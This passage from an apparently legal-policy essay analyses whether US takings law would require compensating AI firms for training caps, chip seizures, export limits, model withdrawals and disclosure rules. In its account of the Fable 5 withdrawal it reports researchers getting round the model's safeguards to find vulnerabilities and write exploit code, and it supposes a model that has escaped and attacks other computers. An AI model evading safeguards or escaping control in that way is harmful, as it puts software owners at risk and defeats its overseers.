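The ruling's point about foresight is easier to defend than its point about the alternative fuel. Companies that commissioned huge coal plants in the 2000s knew about climate change and might have guessed that the rules would tighten. But the option of burning wood has value only if it is profitable without a large subsidy. RWE could also fairly object that Dutch governments had welcomed the new plant while the company was planning it. The German judges would probably have asked whether that welcome amounted to a promise. It was closer to encouragement than to a guarantee, unlike the limits set in 2002, which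 became law after negotiations with the industry.

### The owners who should have had no claim

The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 set aside £20 million for the owners of about 800,000 enslaved people, most of them in Britain's Caribbean colonies. This was around 40 per cent of the British government's annual spending. The enslaved people received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners without wages, as "apprentices", until 1838.

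The owners argued, much as Australian gun owners could have, that they had bought their property lawfully, that Parliament had protected the trade for generations, and that it was unfair to make them bear the whole cost of a change in the nation's moral views.

The difference is that nobody can have a moral right to own a person. Slave owners had a legal right at the time, but abolition infringed no moral claim-right of theirs, so even someone who accepts the compensation thesis has to conclude that Britain owed them nothing. The enslaved people did have a claim, because the owners had taken their labour and freedom and violated their rights for their whole lives. A government that cared about compensating losses should have started with them.

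Some abolitionists accepted the payment because they doubted that Parliament would pass the Act without it. Many members of both Houses owned plantations or had lent money to people who did. If the abolitionists' doubts were justified, paying may have been the right decision, just as it can be right to pay a ransom even though the kidnapper doesn't own the hostage. So the fact that governments have usually paid people in a restricted company's position doesn't by itself show that the company is owed anything.

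### What separates the paid from the unpaid

The degree of danger does not explain the difference very well. The American government pays for flocks with avian flu, which can infect the next farm within days. The Dutch state paid nothing for two coal plants, though a coal plant does its damage slowly and in combination with many other sources. If danger were enough to defeat a claim, we would expect the opposite results.

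The length of notice explains more of the difference in what governments paid. A poultry farmer loses his flock almost at once, Hemweg's owner had a few months, and RWE had ten years. A long transition can be worth as much as a payment to a business that is already earning money, but it is worth much less to one that has spent heavily on something that will not produce income until the ban begins.

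Payment also depends on what the owner has lost. Governments readily pay for objects with a known price that owners must hand over or destroy. They are reluctant to pay for future profits, partly because owners can easily exaggerate them. Denmark did pay for future earnings, but it had illegally shut down a whole industry in a few weeks. Germany paid for electricity that companies had not yet produced, but the 2002 law had set exactly how much they could produce.

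Finally, some owners had more leverage to demand compensation. Farmers can delay reporting a sick hen, gun owners can hide a rifle, and the slave owners had votes in Parliament. Private inventors have less leverage because they are few and scattered, and a secrecy order forbids them to tell anyone what they have lost.

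## Would limits on AI chips and training runs have to be compensated?

AI companies have much more influence than private inventors, so Congress might choose to compensate them for a restriction even if the Constitution did not require it. What the Takings Clause would require depends on which restriction the government chose.

No government has capped the size of training runs, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has drafted a treaty that would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would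 need neither. Nobody could keep more than sixteen H100s (a powerful Nvidia chip), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The cap is low enough that a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach it in about three hours, though sixteen H100s would need about two years. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly four times as much computation as the cap allows. During the halt, which could last for decades, owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models, but would have to power down any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

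Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed limits would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but the main text of their proposal does not provide for compensation. Unless the coalition agreed otherwise, each country would presumably apply its own law. In the United States, a treaty could not remove the right to just compensation, because it cannot override the Constitution.

### Gold mines in wartime

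The closest precedent for a cap on training is probably an order to stop mining gold. In 1942 America was short of copper and of skilled miners to dig it. On 8 October the War Production Board, which controlled wartime industrial supplies, ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping that their miners and equipment would go to more useful work. Owners had seven days to stop breaking new ore and sixty days to stop everything except maintenance. Small mines could keep operating at a low rate, much as small training runs could under the draft treaty. The Board revoked the order on 30 June 1945.

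Six gold mining companies won their claims for compensation in the Court of Claims. The government estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million, but the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958) that it owed nothing. Justice Burton wrote for the majority that officials had not occupied or used the mines and had no need for the gold. He also considered temporary economic restrictions "insignificant" compared with the uncompensated loss of life and freedom in war. Justice Harlan dissented because he thought the government had temporarily taken the mines and should pay for them. He pointed to the lower court's finding that the real aim of closing the mines was to move miners, not to save equipment.

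An AI company under a training cap would have a weaker claim than these owners in two respects. The gold mines endangered nobody, and most of them had to stop work altogether, whereas the AI company could still use its chips to answer customers' questions, forecast the weather or train smaller models. Under the Penn Central factors, a court would consider how much value the chips had lost. The loss might be a third or a half, which is usually not enough to require compensation. The cap would also give each company protection from its competitors' dangerous runs in return.

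The company's best reply is that Burton was writing about a war. His comparison with lost lives makes less sense in peacetime, when the government is not conscripting anyone. But the Court has not always treated war as so important. In 1979 it relied on a case about a wartime ban on selling beer to decide a peacetime dispute. It said in a footnote that the war power was unimportant to the earlier decision, although it also told readers to compare Central Eureka.

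A company might also complain that the threshold is arbitrary, but this complaint has little force once everyone accepts that the cap is justified. DeepSeek-R1 is above the threshold and has not caused a catastrophe, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. They want a low cap because setting it too high could be disastrous. The mine owners made a similar complaint, since disappointingly few of their miners moved to the copper mines. Burton replied that the Board had made a reasoned decision, and noted that the usual remedy for an arbitrary order is for a court to stop it, not to award money.

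### How long is temporary?

A government might instead order a pause of a few years while it decided what to do. The main precedent concerns land around Lake Tahoe, where runoff from building was making the lake cloudier. In 1981 a regional agency stopped most development there while it drew up a plan. The Environmental Law Institute's *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (2002) reports that the moratorium lasted 32 months and that the Supreme Court did not require compensation. By then, several hundred owners had been suing for eighteen years, according to CP&DR, a newsletter on land-use planning.

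In Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002), the owners argued that they had lost all use of their land for 32 months and that the rule about total loss required the agency to pay for those months. Justice Stevens, writing for six of the nine justices, disagreed, reasoning that a moratorium does not make land worthless because the land recovers its value when the moratorium ends. He concluded that courts should apply the Penn Central factors and treat the delay as one consideration among several, although a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. The dissenters also counted later restrictions and put the delay at nearly six years.

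Stevens's reasoning works much better for land than for chips. Suppose a company pays $300 million for chips that will be worth using for about five years. If a government forbids all use of them for 32 months, the company loses more than half of their working life, and newer chips may have made the rest almost worthless. A beach or a gold mine can still be used after a ban of that length, but for chips a temporary ban on all use could be close to a permanent one.

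The purpose of a pause matters too. The Tahoe agency needed time to make a plan, and officials might have rushed it to avoid paying for the delay. A six-month pause to test whether a new kind of model is safe would fit this reasoning well. The draft treaty fits it less well, because Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they doubt that even five years would be enough. A court might reasonably call that a ban with a possibility of repeal. But a permanent ban on one use is still a regulation, so calling the halt a ban would help the company only if it covered nearly every use of the chips.

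### Feathers, rifles and the H20

Under a ban on exporting chips, their owner could still use them in the United States or sell them to another American company. The US Supreme Court's *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) involved a much broader ban. Traders in Native American artefacts owned objects decorated with the feathers of eagles and other protected birds. Hunters had killed the birds legally, before the law protected them, but federal rules prevented the traders from selling, bartering or exporting the feathers. The government wanted a complete ban because nobody can reliably tell an old feather from a new one.

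Justice Brennan held that this was not a taking, because destroying one "strand" of an owner's bundle of rights does not amount to taking the whole. The traders could still keep the artefacts, move them, give them away or leave them to their children, and he suggested that they could also charge people to look at them. A ban on sales to one country is narrower than a ban on all sales, so it is very unlikely to be a taking either.

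The American government came close to such a ban in 2025. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip for Chinese customers, with performance within the export limits that Washington set in 2023. On 9 April officials told the company that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. Nvidia reported a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it could not sell and supplies it had already agreed to buy. It said it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter.

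In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. The government then granted licences, but at the end of August Nvidia told investors that the government had still not published a rule requiring the payment. Nvidia sold few H20s to China afterwards, partly because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them.

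Nvidia could fairly have argued that it relied on the old limits when it designed the H20. But the government had already tightened its chip controls once, in 2023, so Nvidia knew that the government might tighten them again. Nvidia also kept the chips and sold some to a customer outside China. The $4.5 billion loss was very large, but the company's revenue that quarter was $44 billion. No chip company, including Nvidia, appears to have brought a takings claim over the controls.

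Courts have rejected similar claims from companies that import weapons. In 1993 the Federal Circuit held that the government owed Mitchell Arms, an importer, nothing for revoking its permits to import rifles from Yugoslavia. The judges thought the permits were not property in their own right.

A year later the President banned arms imports from China under the Arms Export Control Act. According to the trial court, importers whose goods had already arrived could send them back, leave them in a bonded warehouse or have them destroyed under customs supervision. The court found that no statute or regulation gave the importers a property right to import arms from China, and it rejected their takings claim. The Federal Circuit also ruled against them in *B-West Imports, Inc. v. United States* (1996).

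An exporter has a slightly better argument, because it already owns the chips when it asks for a licence. But the traders owned their feathers in much the same way, and the licence only gives permission to sell abroad. In Feinberg's terms, the exporter has a claim-right to its chips but only a liberty to export them.

Nvidia might have a better case for recovering any share of its revenue that it had to pay the government. American law lets people recover an "illegal exaction", which is money that the government illegally made them pay. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control statute forbids fees for processing licence applications. If Nvidia had paid $150 million on $1 billion of sales, it could ask for that sum back, and a court would not have to decide whether a regulation had gone too far. The government would reply that Nvidia had agreed to the payment, and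 Nvidia might be reluctant to sue officials who could refuse its next licence.

### Inspectors in the data centre

Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to chips to monitor how they are used. They hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do most of the monitoring. A company would lose much less from monitoring than from a ban on training, but it might have a better legal claim to compensation, because physical intrusions can be takings even when the owner loses very little.

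Under Cedar Point, inspectors could probably visit a data centre every month without the government owing compensation. It is less clear whether they could keep a permanent office there without compensation. They would be checking a real danger, unlike the union organisers in Cedar Point, but they would also be occupying part of the building.

The monitoring devices raise the same problem as the cable box on Jean Loretto's roof. The Court decided in her favour partly because the cable company owned the box, and said that a city could still make landlords install their own mailboxes and smoke detectors. So a government would be less likely to owe compensation if it required companies to buy and install the devices than if it installed its own. This is strange, since the companies would probably prefer not to pay for them.

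The rule about sixteen chips would affect small owners most. A large company could leave its chips where they were and let the inspectors in. A university laboratory with twenty H100s, worth about $625,000, might have to move them to somebody else's monitored building and use them over the internet. Many people already rent chips that way, so the laboratory might lose little more than the cost of the move. But Brennan called it "crucial" that the feather traders kept possession of their goods, and the laboratory would lose possession of its chips. Its claim could therefore be stronger than a large company's, though for far less money.

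### Switching the chips off

If a government ordered an owner to power down its chips, the owner would still have the expensive hardware but could not use it. Under the gold-mine case, this may not be a taking, since the mine owners also kept equipment they could not use. But a long shutdown comes closer to a total loss for chips than it did for gold, so the owner would try to use the rule from Lucas about property with no remaining economic use.

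In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. The United States* (2026), Judge Smith of the US Court of Federal Claims noted that the Federal Circuit had sometimes applied that rule to movable goods, and he was willing to apply it to patents. If he is right, an owner who could neither use nor sell its chips might win compensation.

But the draft treaty would require a power-down only when inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing. The chips would still have some value if the owner could move them to a monitored site or sell them to someone who ran one. If chips that had cost $10 million could now be sold for $1 million, the owner would have lost 90 per cent of their value, so the Penn Central factors would apply instead of the rule about total loss. A government that wanted to avoid paying compensation would therefore have good reason to allow such sales. Owners would also prefer this, though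 the law would then be rather generous to a government that had removed most of the chips' value.

### Bump stocks

The closest recent case to an order to destroy chips is the US ban on bump stocks, accessories that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2017 a gunman used them to kill 58 people and wound about 500 at a concert in Las Vegas. The next year the federal agency that regulates firearms decided that bump stocks were machine guns under existing law, and gave owners ninety days to destroy them or hand them in, without compensation.

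Owners sued for compensation and at first lost. In 2019 the trial court reasoned that the government could destroy contraband under its police power without paying. In 2021 the Federal Circuit reached the same result for a different reason. Congress had banned most machine guns in 1986, so if the agency had validly interpreted that ban, the owners' property rights had always been subject to it.

Then in 2024 the Supreme Court decided that bump stocks were not machine guns and struck the rule down, and the owners revived their claims. Slide Fire, the company that had controlled the American market, said it had destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks worth $350 to $1,200 each, or roughly $30 million to $100 million in total. In June 2026 Judge Smith let this claim go ahead. The government argued that it had not appropriated anything because the company had destroyed the devices itself. He rejected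 this argument because the company faced prosecution if it refused to destroy them. The government has made much the same argument in a parallel suit before the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, where it also argued that the rule merely interpreted existing law.

Judge Smith's ruling helps chip owners, but perhaps only a little. He decided only that Slide Fire's claim was plausible enough to continue, and has awarded nothing. Bump-stock owners also did worse while the courts thought the rule was valid, and a justified restriction on AI would presumably be valid. However, the Federal Circuit's reason for ruling against them in 2021 would not apply to chips. No existing law bans H100s, so Congress would have to pass a new one, and the government could not claim that chip owners never had a right to them.

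This leaves Horne, the raisin case, as the best authority for an owner whose chips officials take away. An order to destroy the chips has the same effect on the owner, and it would be odd if the government could avoid paying by making him destroy them himself. In 1951, the US Supreme Court also required payment for a coal mine that the government had seized and run during the war to prevent a strike. Officials controlled that mine, whereas they only closed the gold mines.

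The government could cite a 2008 case in which prosecutors seized drugs from a pharmacy as evidence. A wholesaler called AmeriSource, which had done nothing wrong and had not been paid for the drugs, wanted them back before they expired. The prosecutors kept them until they were worthless, and the Federal Circuit refused compensation because the government had used its police power. Chips held as evidence for three years would similarly lose their value. But prosecutors seize specific items for a specific trial. A programme to remove every large cluster in the country looks much more like the raisin scheme, and the clusters' owners would not be suspected of anything. The government's best argument would be that there was an imminent emergency, or that the owner's own chips were the danger.

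Congress chose a cheaper solution in 1986 by letting people keep the machine guns they already owned legally. Judge Smith thinks it did so partly to avoid paying a lot of compensation. This would not work for AI, because existing chips can train dangerous models just as well as new ones. Scher and colleagues insist on finding the existing chips for this reason. A government that had to remove those chips could not save money by exempting them.

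### Losing a chip and losing a training run

A company whose chips the government seized would probably mind losing its next model more than the hardware. Suppose it owned 10,000 H100s, worth about $310 million at 2025 prices, and expected to use them to train a model that would earn $2 billion. If it sued for compensation and won, a court would normally award about $310 million for the chips and nothing for the model's expected earnings.

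The simplest reason is that the company owned the chips but had only a liberty to attempt the training run. Another company might have trained a better model first, or the run might have failed. Justice Brennan called lost future profits a "slender reed" on which to rest a takings claim, partly because judges are not especially good at predicting them.

Even when the government plainly takes property, it usually doesn't pay for the business that depended on that property. During the First World War, the government took the Mitchell family's land in Maryland for a weapons-testing ground. It paid for the land, but the Supreme Court held in 1925 that it owed them nothing for destroying their corn-growing and canning business. Judge Smith likewise ruled out compensation for Slide Fire's lost revenue, although he let the company seek compensation for its bump stocks and patents.

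These decisions can seem harsh, because a business may be worth much more to its owner than the land it stands on. But the price of a chip already reflects some of the profit buyers expect from it. They pay around $31,000 for an H100 because it can train and run profitable models. If a court awarded a company the full price of its chips plus all the profit it expected from using them, the company would be compensated twice for some of the same earnings.

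A company that has to stop halfway through a training run has a stronger complaint. If it has spent $60 million on electricity and rented computing, those bills are evidence that it invested in reliance on the old rules, and such reliance is one of the Penn Central factors. The company still has the half-trained weights, which may be worth something if the government later lets it finish. But spending money on a project does not make the project property. The Mitchells had presumably spent money on their cannery too, and they were not compensated for the loss of the business.

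Suppliers would have even more trouble getting compensation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government took over security screening at airports, and Huntleigh, a screening company, lost its contracts with the airlines. In 2008 the Federal Circuit denied Huntleigh compensation, holding that its loss was only a side effect of a law aimed at the airlines' responsibility for security. A firm that had agreed to rent chips to an AI company for an enormous training run would be in nearly the same position if a cap made the run illegal, because it would still have its chips but would have to find another customer.

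So the order of events could also change what the government owed. Suppose it first capped training, without compensation, and the price of a used H100 fell from $31,000 to $10,000. If it seized the company's 10,000 chips a year later, their market value would be $100 million instead of $310 million. The company would argue that the cap and the seizure were parts of a single plan, so the earlier price should count. Courts have accepted similar arguments about land, where a city's announcement of plans to clear a neighbourhood can lower the price of the houses before the city buys them.

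## Would an order to withdraw or disclose an AI model have to be compensated?

The American government has already made an AI company withdraw a model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, released two versions of its most powerful system. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

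Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the government had been alarmed because researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) reports that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks compared the result to a cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code.

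On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

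Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, yet its order covered foreigners from every country. It also isn't clear that Anthropic was exporting anything. A customer in Toronto who sends a question gets an answer but never receives the model's weights, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model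 on the answers. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not have restricted ordinary users.

So it is uncertain whether the order was lawful and whether it was justified, but it is still the best available example of how such an order works and what it costs.

### What eighteen days cost

In its statement of 30 June, Anthropic gave no figure for its losses and did not ask for compensation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. Anthropic probably lost a small fraction of the $1.6 billion it would take in over eighteen days at that rate, because its older models stayed on sale and Fable had been available for only three days.

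Investors might have lost more than the company did, because they had learned that the government could force it to withdraw its best product. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) tried to estimate this effect. Its forecast of Anthropic's revenue in May 2027 did not change, but its pessimistic estimate of the company's value soon after going public fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once Commerce lifted the order. These figures are one forecaster's guesses, and a court would be very unlikely to award money for a fall in estimated value.

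Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, which became public on 26 October 2026, discusses the order mainly as a sign of future risk. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company told investors similar measures could follow and seriously damage its reputation. The company also warned of possible "material revenue losses", but in a passage about events in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using its models and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

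### Would the June order have been a taking?

Assuming the order was lawful and the danger was real, Anthropic would still have had a poor claim under the Takings Clause. It kept its weights, and officials did not occupy or use anything it owned. For eighteen days it lost the freedom to serve foreign customers, much as Nvidia lost the freedom to sell H20 chips to China. The Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, so a court would be very unlikely to treat an eighteen-day restriction as one. It would instead weigh the Penn Central factors, which include economic loss, and Anthropic's loss was small compared with the value of the company.

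The government might add that it never told Anthropic to cut off Americans. This reply is weak because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could obey it only by switching the models off for everyone. Judge Smith rejected a similar argument about bump stocks.

Anthropic's expectations are harder to assess. David Linthicum, a technology analyst, told Fortune (2026) a few days after the order that there was obviously "regulatory risk". Anthropic had also said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models. But it wanted a fair and transparent process set out in a statute, and a company that expects a licensing law may not expect a letter on a Friday evening that gives no details of the danger.

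Anthropic's strongest argument would have been the character of the government's action. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. If those models were equally dangerous, Anthropic alone bore the loss from a precaution against a danger that several companies had created, without benefiting from restrictions on its rivals. This is unfair, but the unfairness would probably not outweigh the small size of the loss.

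The only suit described in reports at the time came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers. It relied on Fable and employed programmers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports its claim that it had a contractual right to use the model.

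A contract can be property, but that would not have helped Legion much in a claim for compensation. In Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States (1923), the buyer had a contract for steel at below the market price. The government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output during the First World War, and the buyer sued for its lost profit. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel and not the contract, so the buyer got nothing. Legion was in a similar position, except that the government had not even taken the model.

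### What kind of property are weights?

Anthropic's claim would have been no better if it had relied on intellectual property, because weights are mainly protected as trade secrets. Copyright generally requires a human author, and weights are produced by a mathematical process. A patent requires an invention specific enough to describe in an application, and courts don't allow patents on abstract ideas, which can include new algorithms. Musser argues that most progress in AI comes from better data, more computation and accumulated know-how, which neither copyright nor patents protect well. So AI companies mostly rely on trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect.

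Trade secrets are an unusually fragile kind of property. A patent holder keeps her rights after publishing her invention, but the owner of a trade secret loses them as soon as the secret is out. The protection is also narrow, because it applies only against people who steal or improperly reveal the information. If a competitor trains an equally good model through its own work, the first company has no complaint under trade-secret law. That law gives the company a claim-right that others not take its weights, but not a right to run them or sell access to them.

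An order to withdraw a model does not reveal the secret, so it barely affects the right that trade-secret law protects. An order to publish the weights would destroy that right, but a safety regulator is much more likely to ask for information about training data, methods and tests, because publishing the weights would make a dangerous model available to everyone.

### Recalling and deleting a model

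If Commerce had never lifted its order, Anthropic would have had a better claim to compensation, though perhaps not a good one. The eagle-feather traders received nothing for a permanent ban on sales, partly because their goods still had other uses. A recalled model would also have other uses, since the company could study it or use it to help build a safer one. The company would earn much less than it had hoped, but its loss might not be total.

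The choice of denominator could again decide the case. Fable and Mythos ran on the same underlying model, so if the government had banned only Fable, the weights would still have had paying users through Mythos. Anthropic would have lost all of Fable's value if a court counted each product separately, but only a small percentage if it counted the whole company. Mugler's case would also count against a company whose own model endangered the public.

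Later buyers of Anthropic's shares would find it hard to claim that a recall had surprised them. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's warning in its prospectus that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also warns there that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Anthropic doesn't consent to an uncompensated recall by warning investors about these risks. American law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and it would be odd if a company gave up its claims to compensation by obeying that law.

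An order to delete every copy of a model is the most drastic, because it leaves the company with nothing to study, sell or adapt. The company would compare its loss to the Hornes' loss of their raisins, and to that of the manufacturer that had to destroy its bump stocks. The government would reply that weights are information, that it had kept nothing, and that any danger came from the weights themselves. If the model had escaped and was already attacking other computers, the government could also invoke public necessity, and the company would probably lose.

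American regulators have already made companies delete models as a remedy for alleged wrongdoing. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models it had built with their photos. Few people would expect the government to pay for models deleted for that reason. A company that had trained its model lawfully and then lost it to a justified precaution would have a stronger claim to compensation.

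How much the company lost would depend on what else the government allowed. If it could use the same data and methods to train a safer model, its loss might be little more than the cost of another training run. If the government also banned the new run, the company would have lost the use of everything it had learned from the old one.

Pesticides are a more useful comparison because they are lawful products that regulators sometimes withdraw for safety. In 1972 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to pay people for their remaining stock of any pesticide that the agency had suspended in an emergency and then banned, but not for lost future sales. A manufacturer got nothing if it had known facts that would have disqualified its product and kept producing it without promptly telling the agency. This condition would be valuable for AI because developers usually learn about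 a model's dangers first. In 1988 Congress largely ended the payments to manufacturers but kept them for farmers and other users. Under a similar rule for AI, Legion might have had a better chance of payment than Anthropic.

### Monsanto's data

The leading case on trade secrets and the Takings Clause also concerned pesticides. A company can't sell a pesticide in the United States until it has submitted test results to the EPA and the agency has registered the product. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on its tests, objected when Congress let the agency use the results to approve competitors' products and make some of the results public.

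In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Justice Blackmun reasoned that the owner's main right is to keep other people out, and that disclosure ends it. But Monsanto's claim then depended on what Congress had promised when the company handed over its data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What federal law promised | Could disclosure or use for rivals be a taking? |
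|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No express promise of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | Limited protection, with disclosure and later use by rivals allowed | No |

Blackmun thought that a company in a closely regulated industry could not treat the government's silence before 1972 as a promise of secrecy. After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and could decide whether a registration was worth submitting the information. Between 1972 and 1978, however, Congress had promised secrecy, and the company had relied on that promise.

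This is sensible when a company makes a genuine choice. If an AI developer must submit test results to get a licence, and the law clearly allows officials to publish them, the developer can't complain when they do. But the argument is less convincing the more a company needs the licence. A company that has already spent $1 billion on a model can hardly refuse the government's terms without losing most of that money.

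Monsanto couldn't stop the EPA, even for the data that Congress had promised to protect. It could only ask for money. A competitor that relied on Monsanto's data had to offer to pay for it, and an arbitrator set the amount if they could not agree. Monsanto could sue the government only after this process, and only for any loss that remained.

### Tobacco recipes and training data

Massachusetts made no such arrangement when it passed a law on tobacco ingredients in 1996. Manufacturers had to tell the state what they added to each brand, in order of weight, and the state could publish the lists if this might reduce risks to public health. The companies said competitors would copy their recipes. In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the requirement by two votes to one.

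The two judges in the majority disagreed about whether the law took property automatically or only under the Penn Central factors. Neither accepted that the companies had agreed to give up their secrets just by continuing to sell tobacco in the state. Publishing the recipes in Massachusetts would have revealed them everywhere, so a company could not have limited its loss to one state. The decision's weakness is that smokers have a strong interest in knowing what they inhale, but Massachusetts could have protected that interest and still paid for any recipe it revealed.

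The state could not enforce the law at all, which gave the companies more than money would have. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. Such a ruling could be worse than a large compensation bill for a government trying to prevent a catastrophe, because the government might lose the information it needs.

AI companies have begun to test the same argument. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop AB 2013, a California law. From January 2026 the law required developers to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, the kinds of data and whether it contained personal information or copyrighted work. It covered models released since the start of 2022. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that xAI claimed under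 the Takings Clause that the law appropriated its trade secrets outright or, alternatively, that it went too far as a regulation.

Hattingh doubted that a summary would reveal any secret. If xAI had found an unusually good way to filter its data, for example, it could say that it filters data without explaining how. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries, apparently without giving much away. xAI also said that it had no reason to expect the law when it developed its methods. Hattingh answered that the industry was so new that xAI should have expected rules to follow. Monsanto supports him here, since the company in that case could not rely on the law's mere silence before 1972. But his answer would apply to almost any rule for a new industry, so it can't be enough by itself. He accepted that the law's application to older models is harder to defend, because a company can't go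 back and decide not to release them.

On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case was still pending in June. Under the judge's reasoning, xAI would have had a stronger claim if California had demanded the exact mixture of data or the filtering code, because it could have identified a particular secret that it would lose.

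Some other laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which deal with catastrophic risks, avoid this conflict by exempting trade secrets. The exemptions make the laws easier to defend in court but less useful to the public, because the company initially decides what counts as secret and outsiders can't easily check.

### Writing compensation into the law

Musser published his advice to legislators on the morning of 12 June, about seven hours before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. He first suggests relying less on disclosure. For example, a legislature worried about discrimination could set a numerical standard for a model's results and leave its training data secret. The same approach might work for some safety rules if officials know what standard to set. For dangers that nobody yet understands well, officials need information before they can write the rule.

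He also advises legislators not to make promises of secrecy that they may later want to break. This advice follows from Monsanto, though scholars disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Some think a government may demand any information as a condition of a licence, while others think this would let it get applicants to give up constitutional rights for too little in return.

His most important proposal is to build a compensation procedure into the law, so that a company that thought it had lost a trade secret would go to an arbitrator before going to court. Musser thinks a judge would then be unlikely to strike down the whole law, and less likely to second-guess the amount. The procedure would also let the government act first and argue about money later, which matters a great deal in an emergency. The government would not be conceding that it owes anything by creating the procedure,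 since an arbitrator could award nothing to a company that had only lost a secret every rival already knew.

The idea would work for withdrawals as well as disclosures. If Congress had clearly authorized Commerce to suspend models, set a deadline for explaining the danger, and created a panel to hear claims, Anthropic could have asked the panel to decide whether its loss was large and whether the government had singled it out unfairly. The panel would probably have awarded little, but it would have heard the company's claim.

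If companies sue anyway, Musser suggests that governments should be ready to invoke the exceptions for emergencies and public health. That is reasonable for a rule that makes developers reveal a dangerous test result, but it would be less reasonable for one that makes them publish a valuable training method because AI is dangerous in general. Legislators should treat these exceptions as a last resort, since the Federal Circuit's decision about the burned timber shows that judges may require an actual and imminent danger.

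### Half the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the federal government go much further than restricting AI companies and take 50 per cent of the stock of the largest ones. He argues that humanity should share the wealth because these companies built their models from its books, art, research and conversations, mostly without permission or payment.

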